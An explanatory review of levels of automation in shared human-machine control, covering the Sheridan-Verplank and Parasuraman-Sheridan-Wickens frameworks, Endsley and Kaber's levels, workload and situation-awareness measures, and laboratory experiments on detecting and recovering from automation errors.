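# Levels of automation in shared human-machine control and the detection of automation errors

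## Sharing a task with a machine: basic concepts and measures

Automation means giving a machine, usually a computer, work that a person did before. The machine seldom takes over the whole job. Pilots set an autopilot and watch it, plant operators watch controllers that hold a temperature steady, and some drivers steer while a lane-keeping system pushes on the same wheel. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, ask how much of each job the machine should do and how well the person handles the rest. The level of automation is the machine's share of a given function. It ranges from manual work, in which the machine does nothing, to full automation, in which it does everything without seeking the human's approval or reporting what it does. Concern about the human's share dates back to at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote that some of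 the people employed to monitor automatic machines would still have to decide well and act quickly when a machine broke down (quoted in De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

A technician who handles radioactive samples from behind a shielded wall might move a robot arm in the next room with a joystick and watch it through a camera. This is teleoperation, the control of a machine at a distance. It began with this kind of work, when Raymond Goertz built remote arms for nuclear research in the 1940s and 1950s (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016). Suppose the technician's arm has a newer feature. When the gripper comes near a rack of bottles, she presses a button, and software picks a bottle and closes the gripper on it. The software nearly always picks the bottle she meant. Occasionally it picks the one beside it, and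 the screen shows the same green light as after a correct grasp.

### Who controls the arm

Under manual control, the technician does everything herself, including closing the gripper. Under shared control, she and the software work on the same task at the same time. For example, she pushes the joystick towards a bottle, the software adds a small correction, and the arm's path depends on both. Under traded control, they take turns controlling the arm. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared from traded control in this way in 1978, and de Winter and colleagues still use the distinction.

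Supervisory control gives the machine more of the task. The technician names a goal, such as bottle 14 in the tray, and the machine plans and carries out the movement while she watches and intervenes if necessary. NASA operates its Mars rovers this way because signals take minutes to arrive. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, the operator defines the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it using its own sensors. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), distinguish a supervisor, who can choose plans, redirect the system and take back control from moment to moment, from a monitor, who only decides whether the process is running normally.

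Real systems mix these arrangements. The technician's arm is under manual control while it travels and under traded control while it grasps. In a car with a steering aid that pushes on the wheel and a cruise control that keeps the distance to the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. When control is traded, people can lose track of who is in control. Someone who acts as if the machine were in a different mode commits what researchers call a mode error.

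Authors use the term "shared control" in at least three senses. The strictest, which de Winter and colleagues take from earlier work by Abbink, requires a human and a machine to act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. This excludes warnings and advice, since the person still decides and acts. It also excludes the computers that stabilise some military aircraft, since no pilot could do that job by hand. In this strict sense, the human and machine can share control through a physical link, with both applying force to the same wheel or stick, or through software that blends the human's command with the machine's.

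Niemeyer and colleagues use "shared control" more broadly, to include cases where the robot takes charge of a subtask, such as holding an object for a long time while the human does something else. In Kaber and Endsley's classification, "Shared Control" is the fourth of ten levels, at which human and computer both monitor and propose options, the human alone selects one, and both carry it out. Results about that level are not evidence about blended joystick commands, though a search for the term will return both. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists apply the term to any imperfect automation in which a human matters, although many of these systems trade control instead.

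### What the operator has to do when the automation is wrong

When the software takes the wrong bottle, the technician faces four different demands. She has to notice the error, work out whether she aimed badly, the camera shifted, or the software confused two labels, take back control of the arm from wherever the software left it, and perform by hand the grasp that the software normally makes. The order can vary, since in a fast failure people grab the controls first and look for the cause afterwards. A person can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

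*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, gives most of the reasons operators miss automation errors. To notice an error, an operator needs to know what correct behaviour would look like. This is hard when a company has installed the computer because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can. Bainbridge argues that nobody can then check the decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. The technician can catch errors more easily because she can read a label as well as the software can, if she checks it.

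Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people build up by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it poorly if they seldom use it. To take over, operators also need a sense of the process's current state. Bainbridge observes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over after a breakdown has had no time to do this and acts on very little information.

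Manual control depends on practice. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own inputs. How quickly automation erodes this skill is less certain than frequent claims about it suggest. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Ammons and others in which people learned to keep a model plane level and on target, then returned one or two years later. Their performance had declined, but it recovered in about 15 minutes. That is still too slow for an operator who has ten seconds to respond. The evidence that using automation itself causes lasting skill loss is thin and mostly correlational, because a proper test would require one group to give up the automation for a long period.

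### Silent errors and announced failures

The wrong bottle is an example of a silent error, which is a wrong output or action of the automation that no alarm or message announces. If the gripper's motor overheats instead, the arm stops, a buzzer sounds and the screen displays "automatic grasp unavailable". This is an announced failure, a breakdown that the system reports to the operator.

In an experiment on the buzzer, a researcher could time how long each technician takes to get a hand on the joystick and count the bottles moved in the next five minutes. This would be a useful study of taking over and working by hand, but it would show almost nothing about noticing problems, because the buzzer alerts every technician. An experiment on the wrong bottle would show little about taking over, since the hard part is seeing that the label is wrong and the remedy may be as simple as opening the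 gripper.

A change to the system can affect the operator's manual skill and her detection of errors differently, so an experiment on one cannot replace an experiment on the other. If the technician steers the arm all day and the software does only the final grasp, she stays in practice but has no more reason than before to read the label. If the software instead displays the label and waits for her approval, she may catch more wrong bottles, but her skill with the gripper decays as before.

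Many studies measure how people take over when control passes to them, rather than whether they notice automation errors. In Kaber and Endsley's laboratory task, students removed coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at the centre. The "automation failures" were three one-minute periods in which control shifted to the student, so no student had to discover that the computer had made a mistake. The researchers measured return to manual, which is how well a person does the task by hand once the automation has stopped doing it. Driving research also tends to focus on takeover. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation, and another of 189 studies on the design of take-over warnings.

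Yet accidents have happened because no warning alerted the crew to a fault. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 in which an engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, and the pilot did not know of the trouble until the autopilot itself failed and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. They also describe a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person aboard, because its flaps and slats were not set for take-off. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of this mistake, but it did not work.

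Bainbridge had seen the pattern of the first case in process plants, where a controller compensates for a developing fault and so "camouflages" it until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". People tend to get gradually worse under strain, which engineers often count as a human virtue, but she thought it a bad property for a computer because a slow decline is hard to spot. The Detroit crash is an example of another problem she raised but did not solve, which is who notices when the alarm is not working.

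### How researchers measure these things

Suppose the software makes 200 grasps and 10 are wrong. The technician stops 7 of the wrong ones (hits) and lets 3 pass (misses), so her hit rate is 70 per cent. She also stops 19 of the 190 correct grasps (false alarms), so her false alarm rate is 10 per cent. Both rates are necessary, because a technician who stopped every grasp would catch every error without telling wrong grasps from correct ones. Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the ability to recognise errors separately from the readiness to say "wrong". Detection time, from the error to the response, is another measure. It exists only for errors that somebody noticed, so the average can be short even when the technician missed many.

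Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task puts on the operator. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA's manual for the computerized version sets out the procedure. After the task the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), her own performance, effort and frustration. She also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times she picks a factor is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the 15 choices make the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

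workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where each r is a rating and each w its weight. If the technician rates mental demand 70 (weight 5), effort 50 (3), time pressure 40 (3), frustration 30 (2), performance 20 (2) and physical demand 10 (0), her score is 720/15 = 48. A plain average of the same ratings would be about 37. The weights matter because watching an arm and lifting a crate are demanding in different ways.

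NASA now describes the index as the gold standard for subjective workload, but *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), from the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University, gives it 38 per cent on a checklist of good practice in scale development. It lost marks partly because the developers did not have ten people for every item in the initial set. This rating concerns how NASA built the questionnaire and does not show that the scores are misleading, but it is a reason to want a second measure.

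Another common way to measure workload is to add a second task. The technician presses a pedal whenever she hears a tone, and slower presses or more missed tones indicate that the main task leaves her less capacity. Researchers also record heart rate and pupil size. Averaging any of these measures over a whole session can mislead, because work with automation tends to be uneven. De Winter and colleagues quote an old description of it as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror". Automation also doesn't always reduce workload. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

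Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three layers: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what comes next. Her method for measuring it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict. The experimenter then asks the operator questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The technician might be asked which bottle the gripper is holding, whether it is the one she wanted, and where the arm will be in five seconds. Kaber and Endsley froze their box task three times in each trial that tested awareness.

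Researchers cannot pause real flying or driving as they can a simulation, so outside the simulator they ask questions while the work continues or track eye movements. A good SAGAT score also does not show that a person will catch errors. The technician may know which bottle she is holding when the simulation freezes, because the question made her think about it, even though she let the wrong one through a minute earlier.

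### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who have stopped controlling a process directly. They tend to lose track of its state. When the process goes wrong, they respond more slowly, are less sure how to correct it and are less able to do so by hand than people who were controlling it all along.

In Bainbridge's explanation, the designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, however odd a collection of tasks that is. Much of the rest is monitoring, which people do badly. She cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She adds that making the operator keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

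Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment, and "cannot" may be too strong for some kinds of monitoring. De Winter and colleagues note driving studies in which automation improved situation awareness, apparently because drivers with a motive to stay attentive used their freed capacity to look around. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

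Kaber and Endsley proposed using an intermediate level of automation, in which the person still does some of the deciding or acting. They would choose the level based on how human and computer perform together, both in normal operation and after a failure.

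## The Parasuraman-Sheridan-Wickens framework and its rivals

A designer choosing an intermediate level of automation needs a list of levels. Most later lists are based on one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of submersible vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, so engineers wanted machines for the deep work. But the remote arms of the time were clumsy, and their cameras gave poor images in murky water. No robot could do such work alone, and a machine that repeated one fixed movement was useless for jobs that differed every time. The remaining option was to have a computer help a human operator.

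SUPERMAN, a system then under construction at MIT, was an example of this help. To get a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm onto the nut and recorded a short program that made the arm grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

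Their ten levels appear below in paraphrase, with the technician who fetches bottles by remote arm as the example.

| Level | What human and computer do | With the technician's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | She picks the bottle, plans the movement and passes finished instructions to the arm |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | Software outlines the bottles within reach |
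| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow | Software outlines the bottles and recommends one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | Software names bottle 14, and she fetches it or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | Software names bottle 14 and fetches it after she presses "yes" |
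| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | Software names bottle 14 and fetches it unless she presses "stop" |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The screen reports "took bottle 14" after each grasp |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | Software keeps a log that she can open |
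| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The screen reports only grasps that the software classes as unusual |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | Software decides whether anyone needs a bottle, and whether to mention it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal for silent errors. At level 5, the work stops if the technician looks away, whereas at level 6 the arm carries on without her and any wrong choice becomes a wrong grasp. Level 5 doesn't guarantee that she checks each choice, though. Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with passive monitoring.

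Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in how much the computer reports to the human, and those reports may be wrong. If a robotic arm at level 7 misreads a label, it will display "took bottle 14" while holding bottle 15. By the scale's standard the technician is fully informed, but they still have to find an error that the display doesn't reveal.

The scale also barely covers how the computer gets its information. An arm with a fixed camera and an arm that searches for labels by itself could both be at level 4. Critics also complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

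### Four stages with a level for each

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rebuilt the scale of automation levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine could alert staff to an abnormal symptom (gathering), combine symptoms into a diagnosis (analysing), recommend a treatment (choosing) and run the infusion pump (carrying out). Each stage has its own level of automation, largely independent of the others, so a fully automatic diagnosis can precede a treatment that a doctor chooses without help.

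The framework keeps the old ten-point scale for the decision-selection stage, with some changes of wording. Level 1 now means no help. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one, which removes an awkward overlap between the old levels 3 and 4. At level 6 the human has a "restricted time" to veto the action, whereas the 1978 version allowed plenty of time. References to "level 3" or "level 6" may therefore mean either version.

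For the other stages, Parasuraman and colleagues describe a range from low to high. A machine that gathers information might aim a sensor, highlight certain items or, at the high end, filter out items it classifies as irrelevant. Analysis runs from extending a trend line to merging several variables into one value. Their example for carrying out an action is the photocopier, which may leave the user to sort and staple the pages or do both itself. High levels at the first two stages still leave the decision to the human, but a filter can hide the one item that would have exposed a mistake.

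Two versions of the technician's arm show what the four stages add. The label-reading arm helps her see but leaves the choice and the movement to her. The one-touch arm offers to grasp a bottle for her.

| Stage | Label-reading arm | One-touch arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the camera follows the gripper and zooms in on every label | None: she points the camera |
| Analysing information | High: software reads each label and prints the text beside the bottle | Low: software outlines the bottles |
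| Choosing an action | None (level 1): she picks the bottle | Medium (level 5): software picks a bottle and waits for her approval |
| Carrying out the action | None: she steers the arm and closes the gripper | Medium: she steers to the rack, and software closes the gripper |

The label-reading arm would rate as barely automated on the 1978 scale, although software does most of the perception. If the label reader reports that it has stopped working, the technician has to find and read small labels on a camera picture, but she is still in practice at controlling the arm. If the one-touch grasp stops working, she has to close the gripper by hand, which she may not have done for months. A silent error by the label reader, such as printing "14" beside bottle 15, can mislead her before she chooses a bottle. If the one-touch arm proposes the wrong bottle, she can catch the mistake only by reading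 the label herself before she approves.

Assigning the levels takes judgement. The one-touch software must identify bottles internally to pick one, so someone could argue that its analysis is highly automated. The table gives analysis a low level because the technician sees only outlines and gets little help with her own analysis.

### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their framework to help designers decide what to automate and how far, which the 1978 scale did not attempt. The designer first chooses which of the four stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then predicts how those levels will affect operators' mental workload, situation awareness, skills and complacency (checking automation less than its reliability warrants). If the predicted effects are bad, the designer changes the levels and tries again. Once the effects are acceptable, the designer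 considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts fit together. The designer may have to start again if this second check reveals problems.

Parasuraman and colleagues consider the operator before the machine's reliability, whereas an engineer would normally do the reverse. They do this because, in their view, automation changes what people do and does not simply replace part of it. Of their human criteria, complacency matters mostly for silent errors, and loss of skill matters mostly for the return to manual work.

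For the one-touch arm, a designer might use the procedure to decide whether to raise the choosing stage from level 5 to level 6, so that the technician need not press a button 200 times a day. This would reduce her workload, but it might also reduce her situation awareness. Complacency would become more dangerous because an unchecked choice would lead straight to a grasp. Her skill with the gripper would not change, since software closes it at both levels. Whether the change is worth making depends on how often the software chooses the wrong bottle and how much harm that causes. Level 6 may be fine if the bottles hold coloured water.

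For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 of their scale. They reserved high levels of decision automation for low-risk situations. If a designer automates a risky decision more heavily, they advised leaving part of the action to the human, because carrying it out gives the person a last chance to review the decision. They made an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a human response. For example, when sensors detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core with no operator involved. They considered this justified because an operator could not reliably act in time.

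By this standard, the one-touch arm, which executes its choice after a button press, would already be one level too high if the bottles held something dangerous. Experiments would be needed to tell whether having the technician close the gripper herself helps, since she might read the label first or simply grasp whatever the software suggested.

The middle of the framework's procedure is weak because it depends on predictions about people, and in 2000 the experiments behind those predictions were few and varied. The procedure also has no common measure for weighing an improvement in workload against a loss of awareness, so two careful designers could follow every step and end up with different designs.

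### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Endsley and Kaber published a rival list in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a year before the four-stage framework. To define the intermediate levels they favoured, they split a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the human, the computer or both.

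| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
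| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This list separates generating options from choosing between them, which Parasuraman and colleagues put into one stage. The separation matters for error detection because a person who picks from a computer's list can still be wrong if the right answer was never on it. Under the Rigid System, the human must choose from the computer's options and cannot add any.

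The list, however, merges gathering and analysing information into "monitoring", which human and computer share at every level from 2 to 9. It has no level for the label-reading arm, in which the technician and the software both monitor and the technician does everything else alone. The one-touch arm comes closest to Blended Decision Making, where the computer proposes a choice and carries it out if the human consents.

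Moving up a level in the table can also make one function more automated and another less, so the numbers don't mark a steady increase in automation. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping to generate options but does less of the implementation. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating options entirely, but selection returns to the human. An experiment that finds worse performance at level 7 than at level 6 therefore hasn't shown that more automation hurts performance, because one function became more automated and the other less.

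Endsley has since simplified the list. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, give five levels: fully manual control, help with implementation, help with decisions, supervisory control and full autonomy. A designer sets the level separately for each function, and it can change over time as the work requires. The older lists leave out this change over time and describe a fixed division of labour, although operators switch automation on and off throughout the day.

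### Degree of automation

Researchers rank systems by their degree of automation, which combines stage and level, so that they can compare experiments that varied the stage with experiments that varied the level. The ranking rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that the two systems being compared are otherwise equal.

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation. An arm that grasps unless the technician objects has a higher degree than one that waits for her approval.
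2. A later stage is more automation. Software that chooses a bottle has a higher degree than software that reads labels at a comparable level.
3. A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is more automation. If the label-reading arm also learned to suggest and grasp bottles, its degree would rise.

The postulate about stages is partly a convention. Researchers defend it by noting that a machine that automates a late stage has usually automated the earlier ones too. It also fits the common feeling that a machine that acts has taken over more than one that informs.

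The postulates do not determine which of two systems has more automation when one automates an earlier stage at a higher level and the other automates a later stage at a lower level. For example, the label-reading arm does more of the seeing, while the one-touch arm does some of the choosing and grasping. Ranking them would require measuring stages and levels in common units, so that three steps of label reading, say, equalled one step of choosing. Researchers who use the concept doubt that this can be done, so they compare systems only when one has at least as much automation as the other at every stage.

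A rank shows little beyond order. The gap between first and second may be far smaller than the gap between second and third. A rank of 2 in a study of air traffic control also has no fixed relation to a rank of 2 in a study of process plants.

The concept does allow a general prediction, called the routine-failure trade-off. A higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Proponents call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. They also expect workload to drop, and situation awareness to drop with it, because people turn their freed attention to other things. These relationships need not be linear. If the harm from failures stayed constant up to a fairly high degree of automation and only then rose, a designer could automate up to that point with almost no added harm.

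"When it fails" here covers both announced failures and silent errors, and there is no obvious reason for their curves to have the same shape or bend at the same place.

### Objections and replies

Kaber, one of the two researchers behind the ten-level list, was also one of the sharper critics of such frameworks. His 2018 article on their "presumptive aspects" opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the issue. A framework that assigns selection to the human presumes that the human will actually select, but a technician who has approved 190 correct bottles may approve the next one without reading its label. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) again called for researchers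 to first describe how people respond to various levels, and then build detailed design frameworks on those descriptions.

Kaber wanted to make levels more detailed, not abolish them. As an example, he reworked the scale for automated cars published by SAE, the engineers' society. At level 3, conditional automation, his version gives the driver more to do than SAE's does, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening.

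His article also discusses conceptual complaints about the levels. The complaint that certain levels should never be used is weak, because a classification can usefully include arrangements that designers ought to avoid. It is harder to dismiss the complaint that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. If the software proposes the wrong bottle and the technician presses "yes", level 5 describes the sequence exactly but does not establish whose mistake it was.

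Jamieson and Skraaning went further in their reply to Kaber, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubted that existing performance data are suitable for making decisions about complex workplaces, and asked why the profession's advice to designers remains tied to a model of questionable predictive value. In their subtitle, they recommended considering "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Sheridan himself hardly defended the framework. He suspected that a science of dividing functions between human and machine may be unachievable, and that the design of large systems will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, designers can still use the 2000 procedure as a checklist, but they can't expect it to identify the correct level of automation.

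Other critics think that levels describe the wrong thing. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argue that designers should start from interdependence, the ways human and machine need or can use each other's help. In their method, the designer notes who could perform each step of a task, who could assist, and what each would need to know about the other. The machine has to be observable (the human can see what it is doing and why), predictable and directable (the human can influence it midway). John Lee made a related point in the special issue, writing that designers may gain more from several perspectives than from fine-tuning the single perspective of "who does what".

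Suppose, for example, that two one-touch arms both work at level 5. One displays "Bottle 14?" and a button. The other displays the order number next to an enlarged picture of the label it has read. Both arms divide the functions between technician and machine in the same way, so they have the same level on any of these scales. But the technician with the picture can check the choice at a glance and will probably catch more errors. This seems the most serious of the objections for anyone interested in silent errors, because the levels may leave out the feature that matters most.

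Levels also don't indicate how well the machine performs. Of two arms at level 6, one may pick the wrong bottle once in 20 grasps and the other once in 20,000. Missy Cummings expects self-driving cars to remain only partly capable and potentially very dangerous until they can reason about uncertain conditions at least as well as people do. The 2000 procedure includes a separate check of reliability, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats a software agent's autonomy as a design decision distinct from its capability.

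The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticizes the scale for having only one dimension, from manual to automatic. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control, and full automation looks like the goal. He proposes two dimensions, human control and computer automation, and argues that a design can be high on both. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, previews the result and decides when to press the button.

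A defender of the four stages could reply that they already accommodate the camera, with a high level for analysis and a low one for deciding when to shoot. Shneiderman's criticism applies more to the one-dimensional scales than to the four-stage profile, though it still partly applies within each stage, where the range runs from human to computer. His second dimension also has a limit, because a stop button gives the technician a great deal of control over the arm but doesn't help her recognize when to press it.

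Wickens, one of the three originators of the 2000 framework, replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He recounts where stages and levels came from and argues that the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others. This limited claim leaves room for critics who want other tools as well.

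NASA training slides show an example of such changes. They reduce the four stages to two, which makes classification easier. They also add transparency, the degree to which operators can see what the automation is doing, as a way to soften the consequences of failure while keeping the benefits of a high degree of automation. The slides call this a possible "free lunch", with a question mark. Transparency covers much of what Johnson and his colleagues call observability, but adding it means conceding that stage and level alone do not determine how well people cope when automation fails.

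The defenders' best argument is that their model makes a falsifiable prediction, which is harder to get from a list of interdependencies. Researchers have since tested the prediction by pooling experiments, and the two camps disagree about whether it holds for professional operators. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reject the main evidence against it.

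## Laboratory experiments that compare levels of automation

The idea that intermediate levels of automation are best began as a criticism of designers' priorities. Designers automated tasks to relieve overloaded operators, but Endsley objected in a set of slides from 2000, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, that this approach ignored whether people stayed involved in the work and aware of the situation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* sets out the assumption that, although performance and relief from workload both increase with the degree of automation, a medium degree is best because it also keeps the human partly in the loop.

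If the idea is right, people working at an intermediate level of automation should do better in routine work than people working by hand. They should also cope better when the automation fails than people who have only been watching it.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the second prediction with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped people with the task and then failed. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had over the task. They thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who read a recommendation can skip putting together the facts they would need to work out a route themselves.

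Decision time after the automation fails measures how well a person returns to manual control. Someone could decide quickly at that point and still have accepted every bad route that the system recommended while it was running.

### Help with carrying out and help with choosing

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels on their list with thirty university students, using the box task, in which coloured boxes move towards a deadline at different speeds. The students earned points for eliminating a box and lost points when one reached the deadline. A half-eliminated box earned no points, and nobody could eliminate all the boxes on the screen, so students had to choose which ones to target.

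Students dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing, the second and third levels of automation, and did considerably better at both than by hand. At both levels the student makes every decision and the computer helps to carry it out. In Batch Processing, the student queues boxes and the computer works through the queue.

Results were worse at the four levels where student and computer both came up with options. Endsley and Kaber add in their full 1999 report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, that results were also worse at these levels than when the computer alone came up with the options. It made little difference who then selected an option.

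Kaber and Endsley suspected that having to generate options overloaded the students. A person who receives suggestions while thinking up her own must compare two lists before the boxes arrive. The operators in Ephrath's study who did worse with computer aid may have had the same problem.

A second score, the number of boxes that reached the deadline, ranked the levels differently. It was highest under manual control and lowest at levels 7 and 8 (Rigid System and Automated Decision Making). A designer would therefore choose level 2 or 3 to get the most work done, but level 7 or 8 to have the fewest boxes reach the deadline. Kaber and Endsley treated both results as evidence for intermediate levels, but eight of their ten levels are intermediate, so at least one of them was likely to score best.

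Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, examined whether how long the automation is on also matters. In their experiment, automation at a low, intermediate or high level was on for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. They also did a secondary monitoring task. The experiment included fully manual and fully automated control for comparison. A dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports thirty participants and a secondary task of watching gauges.

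Low-level automation produced the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave people higher situation awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time under automation had little effect on the main task. It mostly affected perceived workload and performance on the side task, which improved as the automation ran for longer. The effect of the level also depended on the duration, since the level with the best results overall was not the best when the automation ran longest. Designers who choose the two separately may therefore miss the best combination.

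Kaber and Endsley concluded that the results generally supported intermediate levels of automation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the performance scores, and it depends partly on how the levels are labelled. According to the dissertation, overall performance was best under Batch Processing. The 1997 paper called Batch Processing "low-intermediate" and counted its success in favour of intermediate levels, whereas the 2004 article called the best level "low".

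The remaining argument for intermediate levels of automation in 2004 was that they improved operators' awareness. That awareness would have to help outside normal operation, presumably when the automation failed, but the main results concern normal operation. The side task did require people to notice problems, but these were drifting gauges rather than errors by the software that does the main task.

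### Coping when the automation stops

In half of the trials in the box experiment, control passed to the student for one minute at three random moments. Students who had been working at Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making were the slowest to recover and dealt with fewer boxes during the minute of manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students being able to queue boxes in advance at both levels, so that they were attending to future boxes rather than the current state of the screen. Similarly, a technician who has given her robot arm a list of ten bottles may be thinking about the eighth when the arm stops at the third.

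Batch Processing was thus among the best levels in routine work and among the worst after a failure. This partly fits the routine-failure trade-off, since the help that raised output also made recovery harder. But under that trade-off, Full Automation should have left students furthest out of the loop, and they recovered faster from it than from Batch Processing. The queue seems to have affected recovery more than the overall amount of automation did.

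Kaber and Endsley do not say whether a message announced the change of control. If none did, recovery time includes the time the student took to notice that the computer had stopped eliminating boxes. Either way, the experiment is mainly about the return to manual control.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing both noticing and recovery. The researchers, at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, simulated a plant that mixed an imaginary chemical for two customers. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, had to keep seven values, such as tank levels and concentrations, within set ranges. Each employee spent about ten hours on the study and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the scored sessions.

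Every participant used four versions of the plant:

- In the manual version, they set all valves, pumps and the heater themselves.
- In the intermediate version, based on Endsley and Kaber's Decision Support, software proposed a correction when a value began to drift and carried it out if the participant confirmed.
- In the adaptable version, participants decided which of four sections of the plant to hand over to the automation.
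- In the automatic version, the software ran everything, and participants stepped in when it failed.

Each 20-minute run included two faults and two changes in what a customer wanted. In some faults the automation failed and the participant had to override it. In others a pump began to deliver less without explicit indication. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute in which at least one value was out of range, and the average number of safety shutdowns in the minute after a fault.

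| Version | Minute before a customer's change | Minute after the change | Minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 s | 8.0 s | 5.8 s | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 s | 6.7 s | 7.0 s | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 s | 2.2 s | 11.9 s | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 16.7 s | 0.13 |

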